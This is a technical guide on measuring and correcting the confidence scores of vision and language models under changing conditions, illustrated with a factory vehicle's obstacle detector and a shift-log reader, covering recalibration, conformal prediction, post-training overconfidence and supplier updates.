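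The harsher level should be the worst that the operating domain permits, stated in units a site manager can check later. A few runs beyond that level are worth doing to see whether the error rate rises gradually or jumps just outside the limit. Conditions are also tested in pairs because a wet floor under emergency lighting may be worse than either alone. Staff should also record every scene under normal conditions, with the pallets in the same places, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the condition. Unfamiliar inputs, such as film-wrapped pallets or a glove over the lens, need a separate set, in which any "path clear" output scored 0.95 or above counts as an error.

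The analyst must next decide how many outputs to collect. If the 12 combinations share a 5% chance of a false conclusion, as the eight situations did earlier, the analyst needs 107 independent outputs above the threshold in each combination, all correct, to show that its error rate is at most 5%. But a model whose true error rate is 1% has only a 34% chance of getting through 107 outputs without an error, and almost no chance of doing so in all 12 combinations. With 400 outputs per combination, the analyst can accept up to eight errors, and the same model passes each combination 98% of the time.

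The second requirement, on obstacles that the model reports as clear, needs more test data. To support a 1% limit on such errors in every combination, the analyst needs 546 independent encounters in each, all without an error, or more than 6,500 in total. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category for validating a medical model. That many encounters would reveal a gross failure, but 100 without an error support a limit of only about 3%, even for a single combination. If the analyst cannot collect 6,500 encounters, they can test fewer combinations and narrow the operating domain to match.

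Some combinations will produce few outputs that reach the threshold. If only 5% of frames taken through a dusty lens score 0.95 or more, staff need 8,000 independent frames to obtain 400 such outputs. Low scores favor safety because they make the vehicle stop, but the report should also give the share of frames accepted, because someone will be tempted to lower the threshold if the vehicle stops too often.

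The results should list, for each combination, the number of outputs, the errors, the direction of any miscalibration and the upper bound. The headline figure is the highest upper bound. Suppose 11 combinations each had four errors in 400 outputs, and a twelfth, standing water under emergency lighting, had 30 in 400. The pooled error rate is 1.5%, well below the limit, but the rate in the worst combination is 7.5%, with an upper bound of 11.7%. The form's entry for maximum error rate then has to be at least 11.7%, unless the site keeps the vehicle off wet floors when the main lamps fail.

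## Choosing a correction for expected shifts

An error limit of 11.7% is hard to accept and keeping the vehicle off wet floors is inconvenient, so someone will probably suggest correcting the scores instead. A correction can lower the error rate among outputs that reach the action threshold by changing which outputs reach it. Some corrections adjust a finished model and others change its training, but all assume something about the new conditions.

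### Rescaling a finished model

*CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, points out that adjusting a finished model requires only its predictions and a set of held-out labelled examples. The factory could therefore adjust the model even if the supplier keeps the network secret.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

p(class k) = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

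The engineer chooses the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on the held-out examples. A T above 1 lowers the scores and a T below 1 raises them. In the earlier example, logits of 4.0 and 1.0 gave "path clear" a score of 0.953. With T = 1.5, the gap between the logits shrinks from 3 to 2, the score falls to 0.881 and the vehicle stops. The answer is still "path clear", because its logit is still the larger of the two.

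With two classes, temperature scaling also keeps all outputs in the same order. Applying T = 1.5 and keeping the threshold at 0.95 has the same effect as leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to 0.988. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't improve the stopping rule if the analyst has already set the threshold by counting errors, although it may improve fusion and risk calculations.

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a curve from scores to observed accuracy that can have any shape as long as it never falls. Suppose 200 outputs have a score of 0.96 and 190 of them are right (95%), while 300 have a score of 0.98 and 276 are right (92%). Accuracy falls as the score rises, so isotonic regression pools the two groups and gives all 500 outputs a score of 0.932. The vehicle then stops on all of them. This flexibility also means that where a step in the curve is based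 on only a handful of outputs, it reflects chance variation in how many of them were right.

Both methods assume that a given raw score corresponds to the same accuracy in use as in the held-out data. *Beyond Accuracy* tested temperature scaling where this assumption fails, by fitting temperatures to 400 clean images per dataset and then adding simulated cloud. At medium severity, the average ECE of the models pretrained on satellite imagery was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Discarding the 10% of outputs with the lowest scores also stopped improving accuracy as the corruption got worse, and for the most overconfident models it reduced accuracy. A stopping rule works by discarding low-scoring outputs, and rescaling cannot fix it when the scores are in the wrong order.

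Pallets in black film resemble a shift that Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) studied in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained classifiers on broad categories, then tested them on kinds of animal or object within those categories that were absent from training. On 25 ImageNet categories, a 50-layer network was right on 91% of images of familiar kinds and 61% of images of new kinds, but its average confidence score fell only from 93% to 82%. Fitting a temperature to the familiar kinds reduced the ECE on new kinds only from 21.7% to 17.8%, and left it at 1.4% on familiar kinds. On a set of 17 animal categories, a method with separate parameters for each class did worse than a single temperature, possibly because it overfitted to the familiar kinds.

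Training on four kinds per category instead of one, with the number of images per category fixed, reduced the gap in ECE between familiar and new kinds from 31 to 23 percentage points. This is a reason for the factory to photograph several sorts of wrapping rather than take more pictures of one.

### Calibration data that imitate the shift

If clean frames give the wrong temperature, engineers can fit it to frames that look more like the new conditions. Salvador and colleagues pixelated held-out images at five intensities, giving six sets including the clean one. Their simpler method fits one temperature to all six sets together. The other method fits a temperature to each set and uses the one from the set whose average score is closest to that of the new, unlabelled images. A sample of 100 new images was enough for this choice.

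The table gives the ImageNet network's ECE on sketches and the average ECE over the 12 pairings of image styles. TransCal, an established method, fits a temperature with importance weights.

| Correction | Sketches | Average over 12 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| Temperature from clean images | 16.1% | 13.9% |
| One temperature from clean and pixelated images | 15.9% | 12.5% |
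| Temperature matched by average score | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| TransCal | 52.2% | 11.3% |

The best method in each column is the worst in the other. Salvador and colleagues say importance weighting failed on artificially corrupted images because the weights were poorly estimated, since the network had never seen anything like those images. The models in the 12 pairings had already trained on unlabelled images of the new style, which may be why TransCal did better there.

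Matching by average score works only if a model becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate. In Su and colleagues' ImageNet test, new kinds of object lowered the average score by 10.8 points, while image corruption that caused the same loss of accuracy lowered it by 18.6. For pallets in black film, the method would therefore tend to choose a temperature from a corruption that is too mild.

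The added images can even be unrelated to the task. For the camera model, engineers could add photographs of fabric and bark to the held-out frames, label each as 50% "clear" and 50% "blocked", and fit the temperature as usual. A confident answer about a piece of fabric adds to the penalty, so the best temperature is higher and all scores fall. This helps if the model will be overconfident in the new conditions, but it makes scores too low wherever they were already right.

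Density-aware scaling gives each input its own temperature. It measures how far the network's internal features for that input lie from those of the nearest training images, and raises the temperature as the distance grows. The method requires access to those features, and it assumes that inputs the model gets wrong lie far from the training data. Su and colleagues tested a related distance and found that it ranked new kinds of object as slightly less novel than familiar ones, although it did much better on a pretrained network. In a comparison for 3D object detectors, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that isotonic regression for each class separately cut one detector's calibration error from 13.0% to 7.4%, and that a density-aware version lowered it only slightly further, to 7.2%.

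### Changing the training

Label smoothing replaces the training label, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, with a softer target:

target = (1 − λ) × label + λ / K

where K is the number of classes. With two classes and λ = 0.05, the target for the right class is 0.975, so the network has nothing to gain from pushing its score closer to 1. Entropy regularisation instead rewards the network for spreading its probabilities. It subtracts α times their entropy, −Σ p log p, from the training penalty. With the common setting α = 0.1, the best score for an unambiguous image is still 0.99995, but combined with label smoothing it is about 0.963. After such retraining, few outputs might reach a threshold of 0.99, so the analyst has to choose the threshold again. Both methods assume that a general reduction in confidence suits the new conditions.

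Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observe that networks are often best calibrated early in training. They therefore save a copy of the early network and then train with two extra penalties. One keeps the final probabilities close to those of the early copy. The other keeps them close to probabilities based on how near each image lies to the centre of each class in the early copy's features. This reduced the ECE of a 50-layer network from 3.4% to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.2% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, with accuracy about the same or slightly higher. On corrupted versions of both datasets, the method had a lower ECE than most other methods at every intensity. But the main comparison includes only other training methods and no temperature-scaled model, so it is unclear whether the method has an advantage over temperature scaling, which takes less compute.

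Some training methods target one kind of shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) presents a training loss for covariate shift and reports lower calibration errors on two simulated covariate shifts. The paper gives no reason to expect the same improvement after a change in the site rules.

If the three networks in an ensemble give "path clear" scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.60, the average is 0.853 and the vehicle stops. Ensembles need several times the computing power of a single network. They help only if the networks disagree when they are wrong, and three networks that have never seen black film may all miss it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, an ensemble of one satellite model lowered the ECE by 0.026 under medium cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud.

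### A comparison on eight natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same data. Their eight image classification tasks involved real changes between training and use:

| Task | What changed |
|---|---|
| Animals; everyday objects (two tasks) | Kinds within each category |
| Wildlife cameras | Location, frequency of species |
| Tissue slides | Staining |
| Mammograms | Scanner |
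| Chest X-rays; retinal photographs (two tasks) | Scanner, patients, frequency of disease |
| Photographs of objects | Image type, such as sketches, and class frequencies |

The study covered 420 models trained with five methods and combined with ten recalibration methods. Some models started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images.

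Models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, regardless of the recalibration method. Model size did not explain this, since larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, and networks of the same design were better calibrated when pretrained.

For single models, adding unrelated images to the calibration set was the most effective correction. The researchers used photographs of textures for every task, including mammograms, and about one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a recent method for shifted data that sets a separate temperature for each input. When the recalibration methods used the textures, the differences between them were not statistically significant. Density-aware scaling gave substantial gains on mammograms, made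 little difference on many tasks and sometimes made calibration worse on tissue slides.

Without recalibration, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks for models trained from scratch. On the animals and everyday objects, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training.

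Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models, whichever of the tested corrections was used. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging worked better on shifted data than fitting one after averaging, but fitting one afterwards usually worked better on unshifted data. Adding textures often made the ensembles worse. A plausible explanation is that averaging already lowers the scores when the members disagree. A temperature fitted afterwards to familiar data would undo this reduction, and textures would lower scores that are already low enough.

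Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on unshifted data. Among the models trained from scratch, this happened on five of the eight tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* reports a starker case, in which replacing the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. In the factory, scores that are too low on ordinary days would cause needless stops.

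### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not change the model's scores, but returns a set of answers instead of one. The engineer chooses a tolerated miss rate ε and collects N labelled examples held out from training. For each example, the engineer calculates the model's error, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right class. The engineer then sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the cut-off q. With this error measure, the set for a new input contains every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

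The set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the new input and the examples together would have been equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets are then larger.

Suppose the factory uses 999 frames and ε = 1%, and the value in position 990 is 0.93. The set then contains every class whose probability is at least 0.07. If "clear" has a probability of 0.95, the set is {clear} and the vehicle keeps going. If "clear" has a probability of 0.90, the set is {clear, blocked} and the vehicle stops. With two classes, conformal prediction is therefore a way of choosing the action threshold, which here is 0.93.

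The 1% applies to all frames together. If 50 of 1,000 new frames show a blocked path, the sets could miss the right answer in ten frames, all of them blocked frames that the vehicle treats as clear. The vehicle would then drive on in 20% of the blocked frames. Calibrating on blocked paths alone directly limits the share of them that the vehicle treats as clear. This is the form's second requirement, and label shift does not affect it.

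To keep the examples independent, staff can count each encounter with an obstacle once and record the highest "clear" score in any of its frames. The formula then needs only 99 encounters for ε = 1%, compared with the 299 calculated earlier. But it limits only the average miss rate over all the calibration sets that staff might have collected. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter version that applies to the one set they actually have. Under that version, staff with 99 encounters can claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is at most 3.0%, and they again need 299 to claim a limit of 1%. Conformal prediction still has an advantage, because staff can use the same 299 encounters to set the threshold and to support the claim.

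Dixit and colleagues also deal with a shift that the robot itself causes. Correcting the detector changes the robot's path, so the robot may see obstacles from angles that the calibration data do not cover. For each simulated calibration room, they calculated how much the detector's boxes would have to grow to enclose every obstacle from all sampled viewpoints. A target of 85% safe runs required an extra 0.73 metres on each side, whereas calibrating on the average over viewpoints gave 0.02 metres. They then tested a four-legged robot in 30 real arrangements of chairs. It avoided collisions in 90% of runs with the larger boxes and 50% with the smaller ones. Three failures in 30 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%, so the runs alone do not confirm the 85% target. The guarantee also requires real rooms to resemble the simulated ones and obstacles to stand still, so it does not cover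 people moving around a shop floor.

Under covariate shift, the calibration examples and the new inputs are no longer exchangeable. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each calibration example by w(x), the frequency ratio defined earlier, when finding the cut-off. It needs the same conditions as any importance weighting, so it cannot help with black film. Label shift needs separate procedures that weight examples by class. Afrin and Shihab treat these assumptions as distinct hypotheses and caution that the failure of one weighting method does not show that the right answers have changed.

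Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the type of shift, but it needs to know the right answer after each output. It then adjusts the tolerated miss rate:

new ε = old ε + γ × (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the set omitted the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. Each miss makes the next sets larger. The average miss rate over n outputs differs from the target by at most about 1/(γn), whatever the inputs. With γ = 0.005 and 10,000 outputs, that difference is at most about two percentage points, so a target of 1% guarantees an average miss rate of no more than about 3%. All of the misses could still fall in the first minutes after a lamp fails, and the method reacts only after the vehicle has mistaken a blocked path for a clear one.

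### Checking the corrected model

A lower average ECE after correction does not bound the error rate. TransCal had the lowest average ECE over Salvador and colleagues' 12 pairings, but it raised the ECE from 6.7% to 14.7% in one of them. A correction could cut the factory model's average ECE from 0.06 to 0.02 without changing the 11.7% limit for standing water under emergency lighting.

*CalArena* also cites evidence that different calibration measures can favour different corrections. The analyst should therefore decide in advance to judge corrections by the form's two requirements. Nobody should change the correction once the team has chosen it. Staff then repeat the error counts for every combination of conditions. They can rescore old test frames for this, but only those not used to fit or choose the correction.

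| Expected change | Data available | What to try first | What this still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A few hundred labelled frames | Temperature scaling | Conditions stay as they were in the test |
| More night work | Labelled day and night frames | A separate temperature or threshold for each | Accuracy at each score stays the same within day and within night |
| More pallets of the same kind | Labelled frames and the new share of blocked paths | Odds correction; for the second requirement, a conformal threshold from blocked paths | The pallets look as they did before |
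| Dim lamps or a dusty lens | Labelled frames staged in those conditions | A temperature or threshold fitted to those frames | The staged conditions resemble the real ones |
| Dim lamps or a dusty lens | Clean frames only | An ensemble of fine-tuned foundation models, each temperature-scaled; for a single model, add unrelated images | The shift causes overconfidence; the error rate remains unknown |
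| Pallets in black film | No frames of them | No correction: keep them out until staff have labelled frames for retraining and testing | The site can enforce the ban |
| Empty pedestrian lane counts as blocked | Old frames with new labels | Retraining, then a new temperature | Staff apply the new rule consistently |
| Unknown gradual drift | The right answer soon after each output | Adaptive conformal prediction | A long-run average is enough |

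Separate thresholds are useful only if the software can determine which one applies. It can use a clock to distinguish day from night, but on a vehicle without a dust sensor it has no similar way to detect a dirty lens. The site then has to use the strictest threshold all the time or add a component that estimates the conditions from the images, as the uncertainty wrappers described later do.

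## Confidence from language models

The camera model's score is its largest softmax output, but a language model has no single equivalent. Researchers and suppliers use "confidence" for at least four quantities, and the same answer can be above an action threshold by one and below it by another.

Suppose the factory adds a language model that identifies the closed aisle from the shift log, where staff record repairs. If the model's confidence score is at least 0.95, the route planner accepts the answer and sends the vehicle through the other aisles. Otherwise, the planner refers the question to a supervisor. A wrong answer could send the vehicle into an aisle where people are repairing the floor.

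### Four scores for one answer

The planner asks which aisle is closed, and the model answers "Aisle 4".

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each token given the text before it. If a model answers "Aisle 4" with a probability of 0.98 for "Aisle" and 0.90 for "4", the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.882. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.94 here. But in a 100-token answer with 99 tokens at 0.99 and the aisle number at 0.30, the geometric mean is still 0.98. Token probability also depends on wording, since the model may divide its probability between "Aisle 4" and "the fourth aisle".

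Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when the software asks how sure it is. Suppose it writes "98". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes a version that starts the score with "0." and averages over the ten possible next digits:

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05), summed over d from 0 to 9

If 9 has a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, c is 0.92. Because c cannot exceed 0.95, the planner would query the supervisor almost every time at the factory's threshold. A related method, P(True), prompts the model to classify its answer as true or false and uses the probability of "true", as in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026).

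To measure agreement, the software runs the same question through the model several times with random sampling switched on and groups the answers by meaning. If eight of ten answers are "aisle 4", the score is 0.8. With ten answers, the score reaches 0.95 only if all ten agree. A model with an 80% chance of answering "aisle 4" each time will still give that answer all ten times in 11% of trials.

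A separate estimator is another model that predicts whether the answer is right, for example from the language model's internal features. Engineers usually train it on past answers that people have marked right or wrong. *BaseCal* (2026) instead uses signals from the version of the language model from before its final stages of training.

| Signal | Calculation | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
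| Token probability | Geometric mean of 0.98 and 0.90 | 0.94 | How likely the model was to write these words |
| Stated confidence | The model writes "98" | 0.98 | Which number the model writes when asked |
| Agreement | Eight of ten answers | 0.80 | How often the model gives this answer |
| Separate estimator | Second model's output | 0.86 | How much the answer resembles earlier right ones |

The planner would act only on the stated confidence. None of the four confidence scores is by definition the probability that aisle 4 is the closed one. If the log is out of date, the model can copy the wrong aisle with a token probability near 1, give a stated confidence of 99, and return the same answer ten times.

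Different ways of measuring a language model's confidence can give very different calibration errors. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B on difficult school science questions. The expected calibration error was 0.38 for average token probability, 0.58 for the probability of the whole answer and 0.32 for a true-or-false check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, while stated confidence was best for deciding which answers to keep. With only 50 questions, both results could be due to chance.

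### The text before the answer

Token probability depends on the text before the answer, so the term alone does not fully define a confidence score. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only that text, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a stated confidence. The scores went from mostly too low to too high.

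The AUROC of the token probabilities also rose from 0.57 to 0.76, overtaking the 0.70 for stated confidence. A supplier could therefore make either signal look better by choosing where to read the token probabilities. Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt, so an engineer who rewrites the prompt may need to choose the threshold again.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the answer is presented. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer attributed to the user.

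### What post-training does to the scores

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Post-training uses example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards to turn it into an assistant. In 2023, OpenAI reported that training on human feedback had worsened GPT-4's calibration. Newer studies have found the same effect in many other models, but they have also found ways to avoid it.

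Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave 22,267 factual questions to five models before and after post-training. Their counts yield the figure that matters for a threshold of 0.95 on the geometric mean:

| Model | Wrong at or above 0.95, before | Wrong at or above 0.95, after | Share of answers at or above 0.95, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% | 11%, 25% |
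| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% | 9%, 31% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 10.7% | 6%, 25% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.2% | 10.5% | 8%, 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% | 13%, 40% |

All five base models would have met the factory's 5% limit, but none of the post-trained models would have. Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold. The error rate above the threshold rose only 3- to 10-fold, because more correct answers also reached 0.95.

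Agreement among a model's repeated answers can also fail to reveal confident errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that a post-trained model had got confidently wrong, 68% of the errors persisted. The AUROC for a score based on how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for post-trained ones, close to the chance level of 0.5. An analyst therefore cannot count token probability and agreement as two independent safeguards.

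Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found a similar contrast. Agreement was well calibrated in base models that answered directly, but unreliable after instruction training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Their explanation is that if a base model were right on only 60% of the questions where its agreement was 70%, it could lower its training penalty by making its most common answers less likely. Post-training does not necessarily preserve that incentive.

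*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites evidence that the models used to score answers during training often give higher scores to confident answers, right or wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

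Reinforcement learning can worsen a model's calibration, but it does not always do so. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in several ways on the same data. The average expected calibration error was 0.034 after supervised training on example answers and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. The training data covered all seven test tasks, so the result shows little about unfamiliar ones. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), a reward based on the model's own token probabilities improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Knowing that a supplier used reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to predict how well its model is calibrated.

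### Published figures for recent models

The most widely reported calibration figures come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, April 2025) reported that o3 and o4-mini had significantly lower errors than their predecessors. By May 2026, the error was 38 points for GPT-5.4 Pro, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7, 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67 for Kimi K2.5. A later version of the leaderboard lists two models that both answer about 46% of questions correctly, but one has an error of 20 points and the other 51.

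These figures do not predict the error on a shift log, because contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions selected because it got them wrong. The selection used earlier models, so it affects newer ones only where they make the same mistakes.

Some of the reference answers were also wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, corrected faulty questions and answers and scored the models again on the text-only part of the benchmark:

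| Model | Accuracy, original and corrected | Calibration error, original and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39%, 47% | 40, 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33%, 43% | 45, 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40%, 48% | 56, 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25%, 36% | 56, 46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20%, 29% | 73, 63 |

Correcting the benchmark removed 7 to 10 points of apparent miscalibration, but the models were still badly overconfident.

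*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) avoided faulty answer keys by using 300 prediction-market questions about events that happened after the models were trained. Nel prompted each model for a yes-or-no answer and its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50 only once, although 60% of the outcomes were "no". It apparently gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so its published ECE of 0.395 is unreliable.

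The error rate among answers with confidence scores above 90 avoids this problem, because under either reading a score that high indicates confidence in the answer given. This rate was 15% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 21% for Claude Opus 4.5, 28% for GPT-5.2, 31% for Kimi K2 and 32% for Qwen3-235B, although some of these rates are based on only a few dozen answers.

A small model's stated confidence may give almost no information about whether its answer is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

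### Harder questions and new subjects

The study by Xie and colleagues, which used an early copy of a network to limit overconfidence, includes a test of this kind of shift. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy multiple-choice school science questions (ARC-E). They then tested it on harder questions from the same source (ARC-C), another set of science questions (SciQ), and common-sense questions (CSQA). The confidence score is the probability the model assigned to the option it chose.

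| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average score | ECE after tuning on the test set's own subject | ECE with the early copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 92.8% | 6.5% | 99.4% | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 6.7% | 99.2% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| ARC-C | 79.8% | 18.3% | 98.1% | 17.2% | 9.3% |
| CSQA | 72.1% | 25.4% | 97.5% | – | 12.5% |

The fourth column adds the ECE to the accuracy, which gives the average score if the model is overconfident throughout. This overconfidence seems likely, since the sums are all close to 100%. The average score would then have fallen by only two points between ARC-E and CSQA, while accuracy fell by 21, so a stopping rule based on the score would have had little change to detect.

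Moving to another science dataset barely hurt calibration. On ARC-C the ECE nearly tripled, but a model tuned on ARC-C itself was calibrated almost as badly, so the difficulty of the questions mattered more than the change of dataset. The factory's long or contradictory log entries therefore need their own tests, even if the training data includes them.

Using the early copy halved the ECE on ARC-C and CSQA, but the error on both sets was still more than five times as high as on ARC-E. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* found a similar pattern in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. When the score was the average stated confidence of the answers in the majority, the ECE was 17.6% on familiar data and 30.5% on unfamiliar data. Training for better calibration lowered these to 9.7% and 18.2%.

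Very hard questions can leave the software without a usable score. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* could extract a stated confidence from GPT-4.1 mini on only three of 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The planner should treat a missing score as a low one.

### Other languages, prompts and long tasks

If some staff write the log in Polish, English test logs are not enough, because a threshold chosen on English text can fail in other languages, as Brom found for Jev.

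Changing a prompt's format can matter as much as changing its subject. Huang and colleagues gave post-trained LLaMA-3-8B the same questions with and without its usual chat formatting. The model made 637 confident errors with the formatting and 108 without it. The base model made 18, so both post-training and the chat format contributed.

In long tasks, the analyst needs to know whether a score refers to one step or to the final result. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 are right only 82% of the time. In practice, an early error changes the inputs to later steps, so tests of single steps do not cover the whole task.

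Scores are also less reliable when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once it has written "so it must be aisle 7", the answer "Aisle 7" will have a high token probability even if the reasoning was wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement was not reliably calibrated either when models reasoned step by step, even in base models. Their theory predicts good calibration only if a model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer, which is harder when the answer depends on a long calculation.

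### Updates by the supplier

The factory's camera model changes only when someone installs a new version. A hosted language model runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can change its weights, hidden instructions, filters or routing overnight.

A supplier can handle requests to the same named model differently, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic sends requests that trigger certain safety filters to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells users when it does. For a narrow set of requests about developing advanced AI, it had planned to alter queries and steer the model without telling users, but it dropped that plan within 48 hours. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) refers to an initial version of these safeguards two days after the launch. A shift log is very unlikely to trigger the filter for AI development requests.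 But if any filter sends a request to another model, the analyst's evidence about Fable 5 does not apply to the answer.

Improving a model can also invalidate a threshold. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model hallucinates, or invents false information, markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. A customer cannot infer from this how many answers above an old threshold are now wrong. Suppose an old version gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, but only 5 of those errors are among the 500 answers that reach the threshold. A new version gets only 60 wrong, but 950 of its answers reach the threshold, including 48 of the errors. The planner then acts on almost ten times as many wrong answers, even though the new version is more accurate overall.

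### What to require and what to test

The analyst can use the same form as for the camera model, but some of its entries need more detail:

| Field | Entry for the log reader |
|---|---|
| Output | The list of closed aisles; wrong if it omits any aisle where people are working |
| Score | Geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, read after the exact prompt that produced it |
| Conditions | English logs of up to one page; no written reasoning; fixed prompt and sampling settings |
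| Expiry | Any change to the model, prompt, filters or routing |

The contract should then require the supplier to:

- provide a fixed model version and keep it available while the factory tests its successor
- announce changes to weights, hidden instructions, filters and routing before they take effect
- mark every answer that a different model produced
- give access to token probabilities, if the score uses them
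- report the number of test answers above the threshold and the number of errors among them, with the prompt and the rule for marking answers.

Kim and Kang offer a checklist for reporting the measurement choices. The factory can use a supplier's benchmark figures to help decide which models to try, but not to fill in the form's maximum error rate.

To choose and test a confidence score, staff need logs with known answers. The logs should include contradictory entries, every language in use, days with no closed aisles and days with two. Staff can compare the candidate scores on one set of logs, choose a score and threshold, and then count errors on another set. As with the camera model, an error limit of 5% requires at least 59 independent answers above the threshold, all correct, for each condition. Staff should keep some test logs on site until the final test, in case the supplier trains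 on customers' requests. Scale Labs likewise keeps a private set of questions to detect overfitting to its public ones.

To detect unannounced changes, the software can send the same 50 questions every morning and compare the answers and scores with the stored ones. Small differences may be numerical noise, but after a larger one the software should send all the planner's questions to the supervisor until staff have repeated the error count. This check can miss an update. If a new version changes 5% of answers, there is an 8% chance that all 50 will be unchanged. If the supplier will not fix the version or announce changes, the site should run a model on its own computers or have the supervisor confirm every answer.

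## Applying guidewords to the confidence signal

Error counts cover only the conditions that someone thought to test. A HAZOP can help find other conditions, and it also covers faults outside the model, such as a score that arrives late or on the wrong scale. The team looks at the point where one part of the system passes the score to another and asks what each guideword would mean there.

### Where the words come from

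Most sets of guidewords start from the international standard IEC 61882. Its current edition is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, lists eleven words adapted from the first edition:

| Guideword | General meaning |
|---|---|
| No | Nothing of what the designer intended happens |
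| More, less | A quantity is too high or too low |
| As well as | The intended thing happens, and so does something else |
| Part of | Only some of the intended thing happens |
| Reverse | The logical opposite happens |
| Other than | Something quite different happens instead |
| Early, late | The timing is wrong by the clock |
| Before, after | The order is wrong |

The standard presents its guidewords as examples, and researchers have changed them freely. Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, considered it necessary to modify HAZOP for automated vehicles because the standard had no guidewords for their tasks.

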